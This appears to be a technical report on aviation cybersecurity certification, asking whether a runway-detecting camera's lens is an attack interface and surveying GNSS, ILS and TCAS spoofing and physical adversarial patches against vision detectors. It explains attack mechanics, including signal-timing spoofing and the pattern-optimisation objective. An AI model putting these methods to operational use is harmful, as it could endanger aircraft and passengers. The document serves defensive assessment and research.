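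The applicant draws the security perimeter around the camera and the detector unit. The assets are the detection function, the camera's alignment settings, the runway position sent to the autopilot, and the model file, which holds the trained parameters.

| Interface | Physical flow | Logical flow | Place in the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance port | Ethernet cable, both directions | Commands and settings in, fault reports out | Included |
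| Model-loading route | The same cable, inward | New model file from the supplier | Included |
| Data bus | Wired link to other avionics, both directions | Aircraft attitude and height in, runway position out | Included |
| Power supply | Power cable with no data connection | None | Included only through any networked controller that switches it |
| Lens | Light entering, with no cable or radio link | No sending program or protocol | Excluded if an interface means a data connection |

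An attacker infects a technician's laptop. When the technician next connects it to the maintenance port, the malware changes the camera's alignment settings, and on the next automatic landing the detector places the runway too far to the left. The attack needs no special equipment, but the attacker needs inside knowledge of the commands and has to wait for the laptop to be connected. These difficulties are not enough protection when the effect is catastrophic.

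The applicant therefore has the unit reject any command without valid credentials. As a second layer, the applicant has the autopilot compare the reported runway position with one calculated from stored coordinates, and disregard the detector if the two differ by too much. Testers then try to change the settings without credentials, fuzz the port and look for debug access that the developers forgot to disable.

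The model-loading route uses the same socket, but the attack can start much earlier, for example when someone alters the model file on the supplier's server. The attacker needs more skill, because the altered detector has to pass the supplier's checks and still fail at the chosen runway. But the window of opportunity may last for weeks, and one file can reach a whole fleet.

A digital signature lets the unit detect any change made after the supplier signed the file. It gives no protection if an attacker corrupted the training data before the supplier signed, because the supplier will then sign a bad model. The applicant could have a separate team test every new model on images the developers have never seen. Testers would need to attempt both altering the signed file and corrupting the training data, since testing the signature does not check the training data.

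**Data bus.** The bus lies within the aircraft's perimeter but crosses the detector system's perimeter. An attacker might get into a wireless link at the gate, move to a data server and send the detector a false value for the airplane's attitude. The detector uses the attitude to convert a position in the image into a position on the ground, so a false value could again be catastrophic. The level of threat depends on every step of this path, including how well the server is separated from the bus. If a filter already blocks the server from sending attitude messages, the applicant can count it as existing protection but must then show that it works.

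**Power supply.** A power cable carries no information. Cutting it is physical damage, and ordinary safety analysis already covers a loss of power. But some aircraft switch power through a controller that takes commands over a network. An attacker can turn off the detector by sending the controller a false command, so the attack path goes through the controller's data connection. The applicant has rated the resulting loss of runway detection as major, so ASTM would not require protection against it. EASA might, because this is a large airplane and the level of threat could make a major effect unacceptable.

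### Where the lens drops out

If the applicant takes an interface to mean a data connection, they would exclude the lens when identifying attack paths under AMC 20-42. An attack path must include an interface, so nothing that someone does in front of the lens can form an attack path. Under ASTM's method, the applicant would exclude the lens earlier, at the check for external connectivity, because the runway is neither a network nor a device, and no program sends its image to the camera.

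ASTM's text doesn't fully support this result. The assessment becomes necessary when information flows inward across the perimeter, and in ordinary language the image of a runway is information. An applicant whose camera guides the landing could hardly sign the sample statement that all information flows outward. The exemption for trusted services does not cover the camera's input either, because nobody provides the view of the grass beside the runway as a service.

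Still, ASTM has the applicant trace information flows only after finding a connection to an external network or device, and all four of its examples are data connections. EASA's 2023 guidance supports the same reading by describing IUEI as "engaging in electronic activities or communications" without permission. That guidance covers managing an organization's security rather than approving a design, but it shows how EASA understands the term. An applicant who reads these texts in the usual way will probably leave out the lens.

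The threat condition stays in the assessment even if the lens is left out as an attack path. A wrong runway position is still catastrophic, and the applicant still has to address it because an attacker can cause it through the maintenance port, the model file or the bus. ASTM requires at least one threat scenario for each threat condition, and the altered model file meets that requirement. The applicant can protect these three paths, judge the remaining risk acceptable and finish the assessment with no empty field to alert a reviewer that the lens is missing.

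A cautious applicant can avoid this by listing the lens and giving the reason for excluding it, so that the reviewer can ask which other assessment covers it. *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020), an Italian military directive from the Ministero della Difesa, requires both the listing and the reason for any excluded interface.

### If the lens stays in

If the applicant keeps the lens as an interface, the later steps need information that a network assessment does not normally provide. The security environment has to include everyone who can place an object in the camera's view. During an approach, that view includes land on both sides of the airport fence, so the group includes airport staff, contractors, neighboring farmers, and anyone who can rent a rooftop. Assuming that the airport controls the ground beside the runway would account for only some of them.

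The window of opportunity depends on how long the object can stay in place and how long it stays in the camera's view. A printed sheet on a roof could remain for months and affect every airplane that uses the approach. At 140 knots, an airliner covers the last three nautical miles in about 77 seconds, so a sheet near the runway could be in view for more than a minute in clear weather. In fog, the sheet might not become visible until the airplane is 300 meters away, about four seconds before reaching it. Fog therefore makes the attack harder when the crew most needs the detector, but it also leaves them little time to react.

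Rating the attacker's preparation requires evidence on whether someone can design a working pattern without a copy of the model. If a copy makes the design much easier, the theft of a model file raises the level of threat at the lens, even though the theft itself harms no aircraft. Designing the pattern may take an expert, but someone else with no skill can lay it on the grass. If the designer publishes a pattern that works, later attackers can skip most of the preparation.

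The applicant would also have to reconsider its protections. Credentials and signatures would not stop this attack because the attacker sends no command and changes no file. A second camera with the same detector would fail ASTM's test of diversity, since one pattern could fool both. The autopilot's comparison with stored coordinates might help, but the applicant chose it to catch a corrupted setting and would have to find out how large an error it could miss.

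Ordinary robustness tests would not show whether a printed pattern can mislead a camera-based detector, because the camera is working correctly and its image of the pattern is neither malformed nor out of range. Testers would have to design scenes to mislead the detector and try them at realistic distances, angles and light levels. EASA's provision for testing from an adversary's point of view allows such tests, but AMC 20-42 does not mention them.

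The choice also affects what happens after certification. EASA expects applicants to assess threats they did not foresee and to consider whether an incident in service came from IUEI. If crews report that the detector keeps losing one runway in clear weather, a manufacturer that included the lens in the security perimeter has a reason to inspect the ground along the approach, while one that left it out will probably start by looking for a fault in the camera.

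## How aviation authorities treat false radio signals

An attacker can feed a false signal to a satellite navigation antenna, as to a camera lens, without entering the aircraft's networks. Authorities and airlines have dealt with false radio signals for years, so these signals are the closest precedent for the printed pattern. The authorities have been inconsistent about whether they count as intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI).

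### How a receiver accepts a counterfeit signal

Each satellite in a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, broadcasts the time and data about its own orbit. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's clock is not accurate enough for this, so every measurement contains the same clock error:

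measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver clock error)

The receiver must solve for four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock, so it needs at least four satellites.

A spoofer transmits imitations of satellite navigation signals. The signal format is public because manufacturers everywhere have to build compatible equipment. Gerhard Berz of the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL pointed out in Inside GNSS in about 2018 that anyone wanting to fake the signals can read the same standards. The genuine signals are very faint after traveling some 20,000 kilometers. A briefing by the International Civil Aviation Organization, ICAO (2026), describes how fake signals from the ground overpower them, and the receiver then accepts a false position, time or altitude.

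A spoofer can control the position and time that a receiver calculates by changing when the false signals arrive. If they all arrive one microsecond late, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock, so its position stays correct but its time is wrong by a microsecond. If the delays differ between signals, the calculated position moves. A one-microsecond error in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 meters. A spoofer can also falsify the orbit data without changing the timing, so that the receiver measures its distance from a point where there is no satellite.

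A false signal can be sent without intent to deceive. A GNSS repeater picks up satellite signals outdoors and retransmits them inside a hangar so that technicians can test equipment. If the repeater is too strong, a receiver on a passing aircraft may lock on to it and calculate the position of the repeater's antenna instead of its own. Berz recalls an incident of this kind at Hannover, after which the German air navigation service provider observed that a receiver in flight would readily show a stationary position. The physical effect is spoofing, but a badly adjusted repeater doesn't meet the "intentional" criterion of IUEI.

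### From the receiver to the rest of the aircraft

Other systems use the receiver's output without checking how it was obtained. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (SIB 2022-02R4) contains the fullest official list of the consequences. EASA issued this fourth revision of the safety information bulletin on 3 July 2026.

A wrong position can shift the map on the navigation display and make the autopilot turn the aircraft without a command from the crew. ADS-B may also transmit the wrong position to controllers and other aircraft. A wrong time can disrupt the flight management system and the fuel calculation. It can also cause the aircraft to discard text messages from controllers, presumably because their time stamps no longer match the aircraft's clock.

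The most dangerous effect EASA describes is a false alert from the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If a false position shows the aircraft close to a mountain, the TAWS issues a pull-up alert, and crews are trained to respond at once. EASA reports that in some cases they climbed steeply without coordinating with air traffic control, and it notes that pull-up alerts take priority over traffic alerts. An aircraft may therefore climb toward other traffic while the traffic alert is suppressed.

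Some of these errors outlast the attack. EASA warns that a misleading position can appear later in the flight, for example during the approach, and that some receivers do not recover until after landing. A crew that left the affected area two hours earlier may no longer be looking for the problem.

EASA considers spoofing riskier than jamming because crews usually notice jamming immediately. However, no cockpit alert distinguishes the two, and each can produce effects that look like the other's. Berz adds that a false signal can make a receiver lock up, which denies service without any radio overload, and that an attacker may jam a receiver first so that it then locks on to the false signal. Such a combined attack is a problem for the exclusion of jamming from IUEI, because the exclusion would cover only the first stage.

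### Incident figures

*Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation service providers, reports thousands of GNSS interference events worldwide every day and says they began rising rapidly in late 2023. African Pilot's *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference* (2025) cites a figure from the airline association IATA that GPS signal losses increased by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Neither figure counts spoofing separately, and a count of signal losses will mostly capture jamming.

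EASA (2026) publishes a list of the most affected airspace regions. The autumn 2026 version has 43 regions for the preceding seven days, six of them marked for spoofing. For the preceding 30 days it has 49, with ten marked. They include Sofia, Bucharest, Tallinn, Baghdad and Delhi, so the problem extends well beyond one war zone.

EASA compiles the list partly from the accuracy rating that each aircraft broadcasts with its position. The rating runs from 0 to 11, and EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad. When several aircraft in one area go from a long period of good ratings to bad ones, EASA infers jamming. To detect spoofing, it looks for impossible speeds, for example when two successive positions are too far apart for any airliner to have flown between them in the time available. This method probably misses more careful attacks that shift the position slowly, because they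 produce no such jump.

### Landing signals

Research on other radio systems shows what a deliberate attack on an aircraft could do. The instrument landing system (ILS) guides aircraft to the runway with two overlapping radio beams, each carrying a different tone. When the two tones are equally strong at the receiver, the aircraft is on the centerline. An attacker who changes that balance shifts the apparent centerline.

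Sathaye and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, spoofed landing signals with commercially available software-defined radios, which use a computer program to generate their signals. One method transmits a complete counterfeit strong enough to drown out the real signal. The other adds a single weaker tone to upset the balance between the tones the receiver compares. Both let them control the course needle on aviation receivers. They then connected the attack to a flight simulator and continually adjusted the false signal to match the aircraft's position. The simulated autopilot touched down between 18 and more than 50 meters to one side of the centerline. Errors above 22.5 meters would put the aircraft off a runway 45 meters wide.

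The experiment did not include a real flight, where a pilot might see the runway in time or notice a disagreement between instruments. Berz, writing before the study, thought an ILS was probably easier to spoof than GNSS, but knew of no recorded attempt in decades of operation. He noted that crews can independently check their barometric altitude. This helps against a false descent path but cannot reveal a sideways error, which is the kind the simulated landings produced.

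### The collision avoidance system

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is the last protection against a mid-air collision. Europe and the United States require it on nearly every airplane that weighs more than 5,700 kilograms or carries more than 19 passengers (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, *On a Collision Course*, 2024). TCAS sends radio interrogations to nearby aircraft and calculates their distance from how quickly they reply. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory and then a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

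The researchers tested attacks on a certified aircraft test system. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9310* (2025), the public record of the first weakness, describes false radio signals, sent with software-defined radios and very fast processing, that put nonexistent aircraft on the display and may trigger resolution advisories. Speed matters because TCAS calculates distance from the time a reply takes to arrive. Each microsecond of delay makes the false aircraft appear about 150 meters farther away, so a slow attacker cannot simulate a close one.

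In the other attack, the attacker impersonates a ground station. According to PT Security's *CVE-2024-11166*, a single type of request can set TCAS to its lowest sensitivity and disable resolution advisories. This works without jamming because the equipment accepts a correctly formatted command from a sender it cannot identify.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats both weaknesses in TCAS II as cyber vulnerabilities. It published them in an industrial control systems advisory on 21 January 2025, alongside advisories on Siemens industrial controllers and a ZF stability system (CISA, 2025). *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (CISA, 2025) gives a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and lists TCAS II version 7.1 and earlier as affected. It classifies the false aircraft as "reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision" and describes the weaknesses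 as exploitable from an "adjacent network", which in this scoring system includes short-range radio.

The false aircraft has a separate score of 6, based on high attack complexity, no need for a login or help from a user, and harm only to the integrity of the information. Security engineers would describe forged messages on a computer network in the same terms, although here the signals arrive through an antenna.

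CISA does not certify aircraft, so its classification does not bind an applicant or the FAA. However, GCVE's *CVE-2024-11166* records that consultation with the FAA and the researchers led to the conclusion that operators can fully remove the ground-station weakness by changing to the newer collision avoidance system ACAS X or by upgrading the transponder. Transponders built to standards older than RTCA's DO-181F are at risk. The remedy therefore comes from performance standards for particular equipment, and an aircraft maker could apply it without deciding whether the attack was IUEI.

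### Conflicting evidence on scope

The strongest support for counting false navigation signals as IUEI is the FAA's 2024 list of vulnerability sources, which includes "GPS and satellite-based augmentation system digital data" and "wireless aircraft sensors and sensor networks". The FAA also expects the applicant's risk analysis to cover every threat condition associated with the system's external interfaces, which in any ordinary sense include antennas.

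The words "digital data" limit how much this proves. A spoofer who falsifies the orbit data in a satellite message attacks digital data, but one who copies the message exactly and changes only its arrival time produces a false position from correct data. Berz regards the measured distances as more important to protect than the data, so a literal reading of the FAA's phrase would leave out the more serious attack. The FAA probably did not intend this distinction, but an applicant who wants to exclude timing attacks could argue for it.

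The item on wireless sensors is weaker support. It most naturally means sensors that report by radio, such as a tire pressure gauge that sends readings to an aircraft computer. Forging those readings means forging messages on a network. The phrase does not obviously include sensors that observe the outside world, and a camera connected by cable is not wireless.

People in civil aviation used to regard spoofing, in Berz's summary, as "not our problem". They assumed that only advanced militaries could spoof signals, and that if it happened, the armed forces would manage it and the authorities would close the airspace. Berz attributes the change in this view partly to the Hannover repeater and partly to cheap equipment that a skilled amateur can buy legally. The older view may help explain why DO-326A, published in 2014, omits GPS and similar national services from its scope, though the standard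 does not give this as its reason.

*Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Vulnerabilities* (Bandieri, 2024), a presentation by an EASA expert, treats mitigating the causes of GNSS interference as a security matter and mitigating its effects as a safety matter. According to Bandieri, the interference is intentional but most likely results from electronic warfare in which civil aviation is not the main target.

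Under this division, finding and shutting down a transmitter is security work, while training a crew to ignore a false terrain warning is safety work. A receiver that detects false signals is harder to classify. It mitigates the effect of a transmitter without removing it, which suggests safety work, but airworthiness security exists to make aircraft withstand deliberate acts of this kind. The presentation concerns flight operations and does not mention IUEI, so it is weak evidence that EASA would exclude spoofing from a security risk assessment for a new design.

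Bandieri's point about the target raises a separate difficulty, because a military unit that spoofs GPS to misdirect drones intends the false signal but may not intend to affect an airliner overhead. The published definitions require human action that could affect the aircraft, but they don't require the action to be aimed at it. The word "intentional" in the threat's name could still support a narrower reading that does.

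### What EASA asks for in practice

EASA's bulletin falls on the safety side of this division. Its reference publications are regulations on operations, occurrence reporting and air traffic management, and EUROCONTROL guidelines on interference testing. They do not include AMC 20-42 or ED-202A. The bulletin's recommendations are not mandatory. EASA states that the problem is not currently an "unsafe condition" that would justify an airworthiness directive, which it uses to require changes to aircraft already in service. It reserves the right to issue a directive later.

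EASA evidently sets a high threshold for an unsafe condition. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia, where the airport had no landing guidance other than GNSS. Bandieri reports that two flights diverted to an airport with other equipment and that EASA did not consider the situation unsafe. The agency seems to have given more weight to the working alternative than to the GNSS interference.

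The bulletin asks manufacturers to assess how jamming and spoofing affect their products, including the cumulative effect when several systems fail together. This resembles the part of a product information security risk assessment (PISRA) that deals with threat conditions. But the bulletin doesn't require an attack path or a level of threat, because thousands of events a day already show that attacks are feasible. The assessment also covers jamming, which the definition of IUEI excludes. A manufacturer could therefore follow the recommendation completely and have done only part of a PISRA, plus some work that a PISRA does not require.

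EASA takes spoofing more seriously than jamming in its reporting rules. Airlines need not report jamming that did not affect safety, because EASA can monitor it from ADS-B data. EASA wants all spoofing events reported so that it can evaluate their effect on each aircraft type as part of continuing airworthiness. Spoofing therefore concerns the aircraft's design approval as well as its crew, even though EASA does not call it airworthiness security.

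### What the standards committee has recorded

The committee that writes the DO-326A family (SC-216 at RTCA and WG-72 at EUROCAE) came closest to addressing the question on 8 October 2024. According to the minutes (RTCA, 2024), one presenter in a discussion of older systems analyzed attacks as manipulation of the rate, size and content of data. Philip Watson of Panasonic gave spoofing as an example of an input that looks valid but causes an unintended function. Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace replied that spoofing counts as manipulation of data content because it introduces incorrect information.

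Schwindt's argument fits a counterfeit GPS signal well and would make up for the absence of "forged data" from DO-326A. But he was speaking about data in general, nobody mentioned radio signals, and the minutes record a comment, not a decision.

Later minutes add very little about spoofing. In the June 2025 minutes (RTCA, 2025), a member "raised concerns regarding GPS spoofing". The remark appears among notes on where and when to hold future meetings, with no discussion or outcome recorded. Spoofing does not appear in RTCA's spring 2025 minutes or in its September minutes (RTCA, 2025).

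According to the September minutes, the FAA told the committee that it was revising both its proposed rule and the accompanying advisory circular, AC 20-200. The FAA could settle the matter for applicants in the United States by explaining in the circular whether "digital data" includes the signals that carry it.

### Receivers designed to resist spoofing

While the scope has remained unclear, the bodies responsible for navigation equipment have worked on the receivers. Berz reports that ICAO, RTCA and EUROCAE agreed to make the next generation of receivers, which use two frequencies and more than one satellite system, more robust against interference and spoofing. He says the difficulty was deciding how to do this.

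Some measures help detect false signals. A receiver can monitor its amplification, the strength of the signal relative to noise, and sudden changes in its clock error. It can also reject data that imply movement no aircraft could make. A simple check could use the switch that detects weight on the wheels to identify a stationary position as wrong in flight, but the receiver would then depend on the switch, and engineers would have to consider what happens when the switch fails.

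Authentication is a more fundamental measure. The satellite system adds a cryptographic code to its message, and the receiver uses the code to confirm who sent it. Berz describes three problems with using it during an approach:

- The receiver has to warn of a fault within six seconds in the approaches he considers, which leaves little time to receive a long code.
- An attacker could send a short pulse every six seconds to destroy part of the code, so authentication might make jamming easier.
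- Authenticating the navigation data does not protect the measured distances, because an attacker can record genuine signals and replay them late.

He suggests authenticating once or twice before the approach begins and relying on other checks after that. He also thinks an automatic comparison with barometric altitude may be simpler and more useful.

One landing system, the ground-based augmentation system (GBAS), already includes authentication. GBAS sends the aircraft a description of its approach path by radio, and an attacker could try to substitute a false path. The standards require authentication of this message for landings in the poorest visibility and recommend it for less demanding landings. Because this protection is built into the radio standard, each aircraft maker does not need to argue about IUEI.

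Better receivers will take a long time to reach the fleet. A transport aircraft lasts about 30 years, with perhaps one modest electronics upgrade, while spoofing equipment improves much faster. Berz also rules out the directional antennas that military aircraft use to reject false signals, because they add drag and are difficult to install. A paper before the ICAO Assembly goes further, calling for RTCA and EUROCAE to develop more resilient aircraft architectures with signal authentication and military technologies. It also calls for standards that suit retrofitting as far as possible.

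### How far the precedent reaches

CISA has classified two attacks through an antenna as cyber vulnerabilities, and the FAA lists satellite navigation data as a source of such vulnerabilities. These positions weaken any claim that a security threat has to enter through a network port. An applicant who excludes every signal from outside the aircraft on principle would have difficulty reconciling that with either position.

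The same evidence is less useful for cameras. CISA's phrase "reliance on untrusted inputs" accurately describes a runway detector's use of whatever lies in the grass, but "adjacent network" doesn't fit, because a printed sheet and a camera share no protocol. A GPS signal or a transponder reply has a format, an expected sender and a defined meaning, so in ASTM's terms it is both a logical and a physical flow, whereas light from the ground is only a physical one.

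Most of the protections also depend on those features. A receiver can check whether a signal is suspiciously strong or carries the right code, but light reflected from a printed pattern has ordinary strength and carries no code. Comparison with an independent source is the protection that transfers best, using, for example, barometric altitude for the receiver or stored runway coordinates for the detector.

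A spoofed receiver also calculates correctly from counterfeit signals, whereas nothing about the printed pattern is counterfeit and the error arises in the detector. Someone who accepts Schwindt's view that spoofing manipulates data content would still have to show which data the attacker manipulated.

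## How physical scenes and signals deceive learned detectors

Several stages process the light from the printed pattern before the autopilot receives a runway position. Each stage has its own checks, and the pattern can pass nearly all of them.

### From the scene to the output

A vision-based landing system finds the runway in an image, uses it to calculate the aircraft's position, and may pass the result to guidance and control. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on runway image datasets, reviews several such systems, including some that researchers have tried in flight or in simulators. The detector often looks for points with known coordinates, such as the runway corners. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a detector that outputs each point's place in the image and an estimate of its own uncertainty. A navigation filter needs that estimate to combine the point with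 other measurements.

| Stage | What happens | Typical checks | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | The runway, the grass and anything on them reflect or emit light | None aboard the aircraft | Who put an object there, and why |
| Sensor | Each pixel turns light into a voltage and then a number | Dead pixels, lost images | Where the light or the voltage came from |
| Digital data | A cable carries the numbers to the computer | Corruption on the way | Whether the numbers were right to begin with |
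| Learned detector | Software calculates the runway points | Image size and format | Which features of the image produced the answer |
| Output | The system calculates a position and passes it on | Agreement among the points and with other instruments | Errors that agree with one another |

A checksum can show that an image did not change between the camera and the computer, but an accurate image of a deceptive printed pattern still passes this check. So does an image that an attacker corrupted inside the sensor before the checksum was computed.

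The output stage has the best chance of catching a deception. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find a bad measurement by comparing it with the others. The system calculates the aircraft position that best fits all the runway points, works out where each point should appear from that position, and rejects the result if the expected and detected points differ too much.

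*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates how large an error could escape such a check. One kilometer from the runway, the limit on the undetected error along the approach is over 400 meters with four points and about 32 meters with twenty. These limits cover faults in one or two points at a time, and using them in service requires knowing how often the detector gets a point wrong. Engineers can estimate that rate for ordinary errors, but an attacker may cause errors on every approach to one runway. A pattern that moved all the points consistently, as if the aircraft were farther to the right, would also leave little mismatch to detect, though it is unknown whether anyone can make such a pattern.

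### Why a small change can have a large effect

A detector calculates a confidence score from an image's pixels and reports a runway if the score is above a threshold. The decision boundary separates images that score above the threshold from those that score below it. An attacker looks for the smallest practical change that moves an image across this boundary.

A very simple detector shows why that change can be small. Suppose it multiplies the brightness x of each pixel by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

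score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the attacker changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the score, the total drop is ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the score drops by 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.02. A detector can therefore tolerate random noise but still fail when an attacker chooses the changes. Real detectors are more complex, but many behave roughly this way for small changes to a given image.

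A physical attacker uses an adversarial patch, which is a large change confined to a small area, because nobody on the ground can alter every pixel in an aircraft's camera image.

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can calculate which changes to a pattern will best deceive it. Without a copy, the attacker can try many patterns on the detector and observe its outputs. *ColorFD* (2026) did this with four plain-colored patches on each of 407 aircraft in overhead images. In digital tests, the patches hid about 80% of the aircraft from one detector, while random noise hid about 3%. An attacker who cannot query the target either can only design the pattern on a different detector and hope that it also deceives the target. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a printable patch for the hull of an uncrewed boat caused 18% to 23% of detections to fail when the attacker had full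 access to the detector, but only 5% to 8% against a detector of another type that the attacker had not used.

### Making the effect survive distance, angle and light

A pattern designed for one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves. Athalye and colleagues (2018) addressed this with expectation over transformation, which optimizes the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) applied printed patterns to road signs and tested them at different distances and angles. In a common form, the objective is:

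δ* = arg min over δ of { E[ L( f( A(x, δ, t) ) ) ] + λR(δ) }

- δ is the pattern, and δ* is the best pattern found.
- x is an image of the scene without the pattern, drawn from a collection of images.
- t is a transformation drawn from a chosen set, such as a change of distance, angle or brightness.
- A(x, δ, t) is the image after the computer has transformed the pattern and inserted it.
- f is the detector.
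- L is the loss, a number the attacker wants to make small. For an attack that hides the runway, it can be the detector's confidence that a runway is present.
- E is the expected value, in practice an average over many images and transformations.
- R(δ) is a penalty for patterns that are hard to reproduce physically, and λ sets how much it counts.

Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's confidence to 0.05 in two views but leaves it at 0.95 in a third, while a second pattern lowers it to 0.30 in all three. The second pattern scores better on the objective because its average is 0.30, compared with 0.35 for the first. If the detector's threshold is 0.5, the second pattern hides the runway in every view, while the detector still finds it in the third view with the first pattern.

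An adversarial pattern designed with simulated views is only as good as those views. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) included in their simulation the colors a particular printer could produce, the size of the flat panel on a vehicle, and the detail lost at altitude. In their setup each pixel covered 5.6 centimeters of ground, so a two-meter panel was only about 36 pixels wide, and any detail smaller than a pixel blurred together.

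An attacker can control even less of a landing camera's image. On a normal three-degree approach, a sheet flat on the grass appears at only about 5% of its true length. If each pixel covers 0.02 degrees, a sheet ten meters square seen from one kilometer is about 29 pixels wide and one or two pixels high. An applicant rating this attack should therefore be careful about applying results from cameras that look straight down or straight ahead.

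### Physical tests of printed patterns

Researchers have tested attacks that use passive objects, active emitters such as lasers, and electromagnetic energy that acts on the sensor's electronics. Attacks using printed patches are the most studied, but there seems to be no published physical attack on a runway detector. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to adversarial attack among three challenges facing such detectors. *ColorFD* is related, but its physical test used four metal scale models of airliners and a camera in one fixed position, so it gives no success rate for full-size aircraft.

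The closest outdoor evidence comes from cameras looking down at cars. Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes tests on three cars from heights of about 40 and 60 meters, with 7,351 frames in all. In digital tests, patches around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 86% and a patch on the roof reduced it by 73%. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better. In sunlight at the 40-meter site, confidence was 25% to 29% of its normal value with the roof patch and 43% to 75% with the surrounding patches. These figures are average confidence, not the share of cars missed. The paper's table of physical results also cites an earlier experiment, apparently *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), so the two papers may not be independent evidence. The 2021 paper describes the threat as realistic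 but dependent on weather, light and distance.

Other attempts failed. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches tested in a desert were "entirely ineffective". Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from their printed decals, but their test could only rule out success rates above 13.3%. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test could not show that the simulation was wrong.

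Shrestha and colleagues also compared every digital result with that of a control patch of the same size. Most of the apparent success against object detectors came simply from having an object on the vehicle, and the chosen pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. Without this control, researchers can easily attribute to the pattern an effect that a plain sheet would have had.

Printing accounts for part of the gap between digital and physical results. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed versions, although this count includes differences too small to matter. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that position and scene brightness affected real patches in ways its digital tests did not reproduce.

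Some researchers report much better transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) claims consistently high success with printed patches in real driving scenes. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, but its patches were strongest at 1 to 1.5 meters, a range that has little relevance to aircraft. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticizes the field for presenting isolated successes that do not show where a patch stops working. The failed tests used views from above and the successful ones mostly used views from nearby, so both sets of results can be correct.

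### From a detector to a complete system

A patch that fools a detector may not fool the product that contains it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks for hiding road signs on four commercial car models. They started about 50 meters from each sign, drove toward it at 5 miles per hour and ran every test three times. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar detectors. On the commercial cars, 28 of the 30 test combinations failed every time and the other two succeeded every time, an overall success rate of 6.67%.

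Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it had disappeared, until they passed its location. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign needs to be detected only once. If the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding it each time will hide it all ten times only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An attack with a 10% chance of creating a false sign each time will succeed at least once 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

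Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, however. The car without memory also resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. Still, a landing system that remembered the runway after one good detection would probably be harder to blind with a pattern but easier to mislead with a false runway.

### Infrared detectors

A thermal camera records heat, so printed colors matter much less than an object's temperature and shape. Early attacks used light bulbs and heating films. As *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out, these need a power supply and careful control, and newer attacks mostly use passive materials that block heat.

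In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut a heat-blocking sheet into a calculated shape that appeared as a cold area on a person's body. The person then walked toward the camera from 45 meters away to 15 meters. The table shows how often the detector missed the person at three confidence thresholds.

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
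|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

An attack's success rate means little without the detection threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this attack almost always succeeds at long range, but an operator who lowered the threshold to 0.1 would still detect the person about 90% of the time, with more false alarms.

The results also vary widely between runs. In separate tests at 20 meters with a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed a moving person 74% of the time and a person standing still at night 96% of the time, compared with 31% for the walk through the same range. Yong and colleagues' tables give percentages without frame counts, so it is hard to judge how much of this variation is chance.

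This attack worked best at long range, unlike most printed patches. The reason may be that its simple outline survives in a small image that would blur a detailed pattern, while at close range the detector has much more information about the person. An applicant therefore cannot assume that distance protects an infrared sensor.

Adding a second type of camera may help less than expected. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single patch that deceived detectors in both visible and infrared images of a car, because its colors also changed how warm each part of the surface appeared.

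### Laser pulses and projected light

An attacker can aim laser pulses at a lidar that resemble its own, and the lidar registers them as reflections because they arrive through the same physical channel. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) is an early account of this weakness. False pulses can create points where there is no object, and interference with the scan can remove points that belong to a real object.

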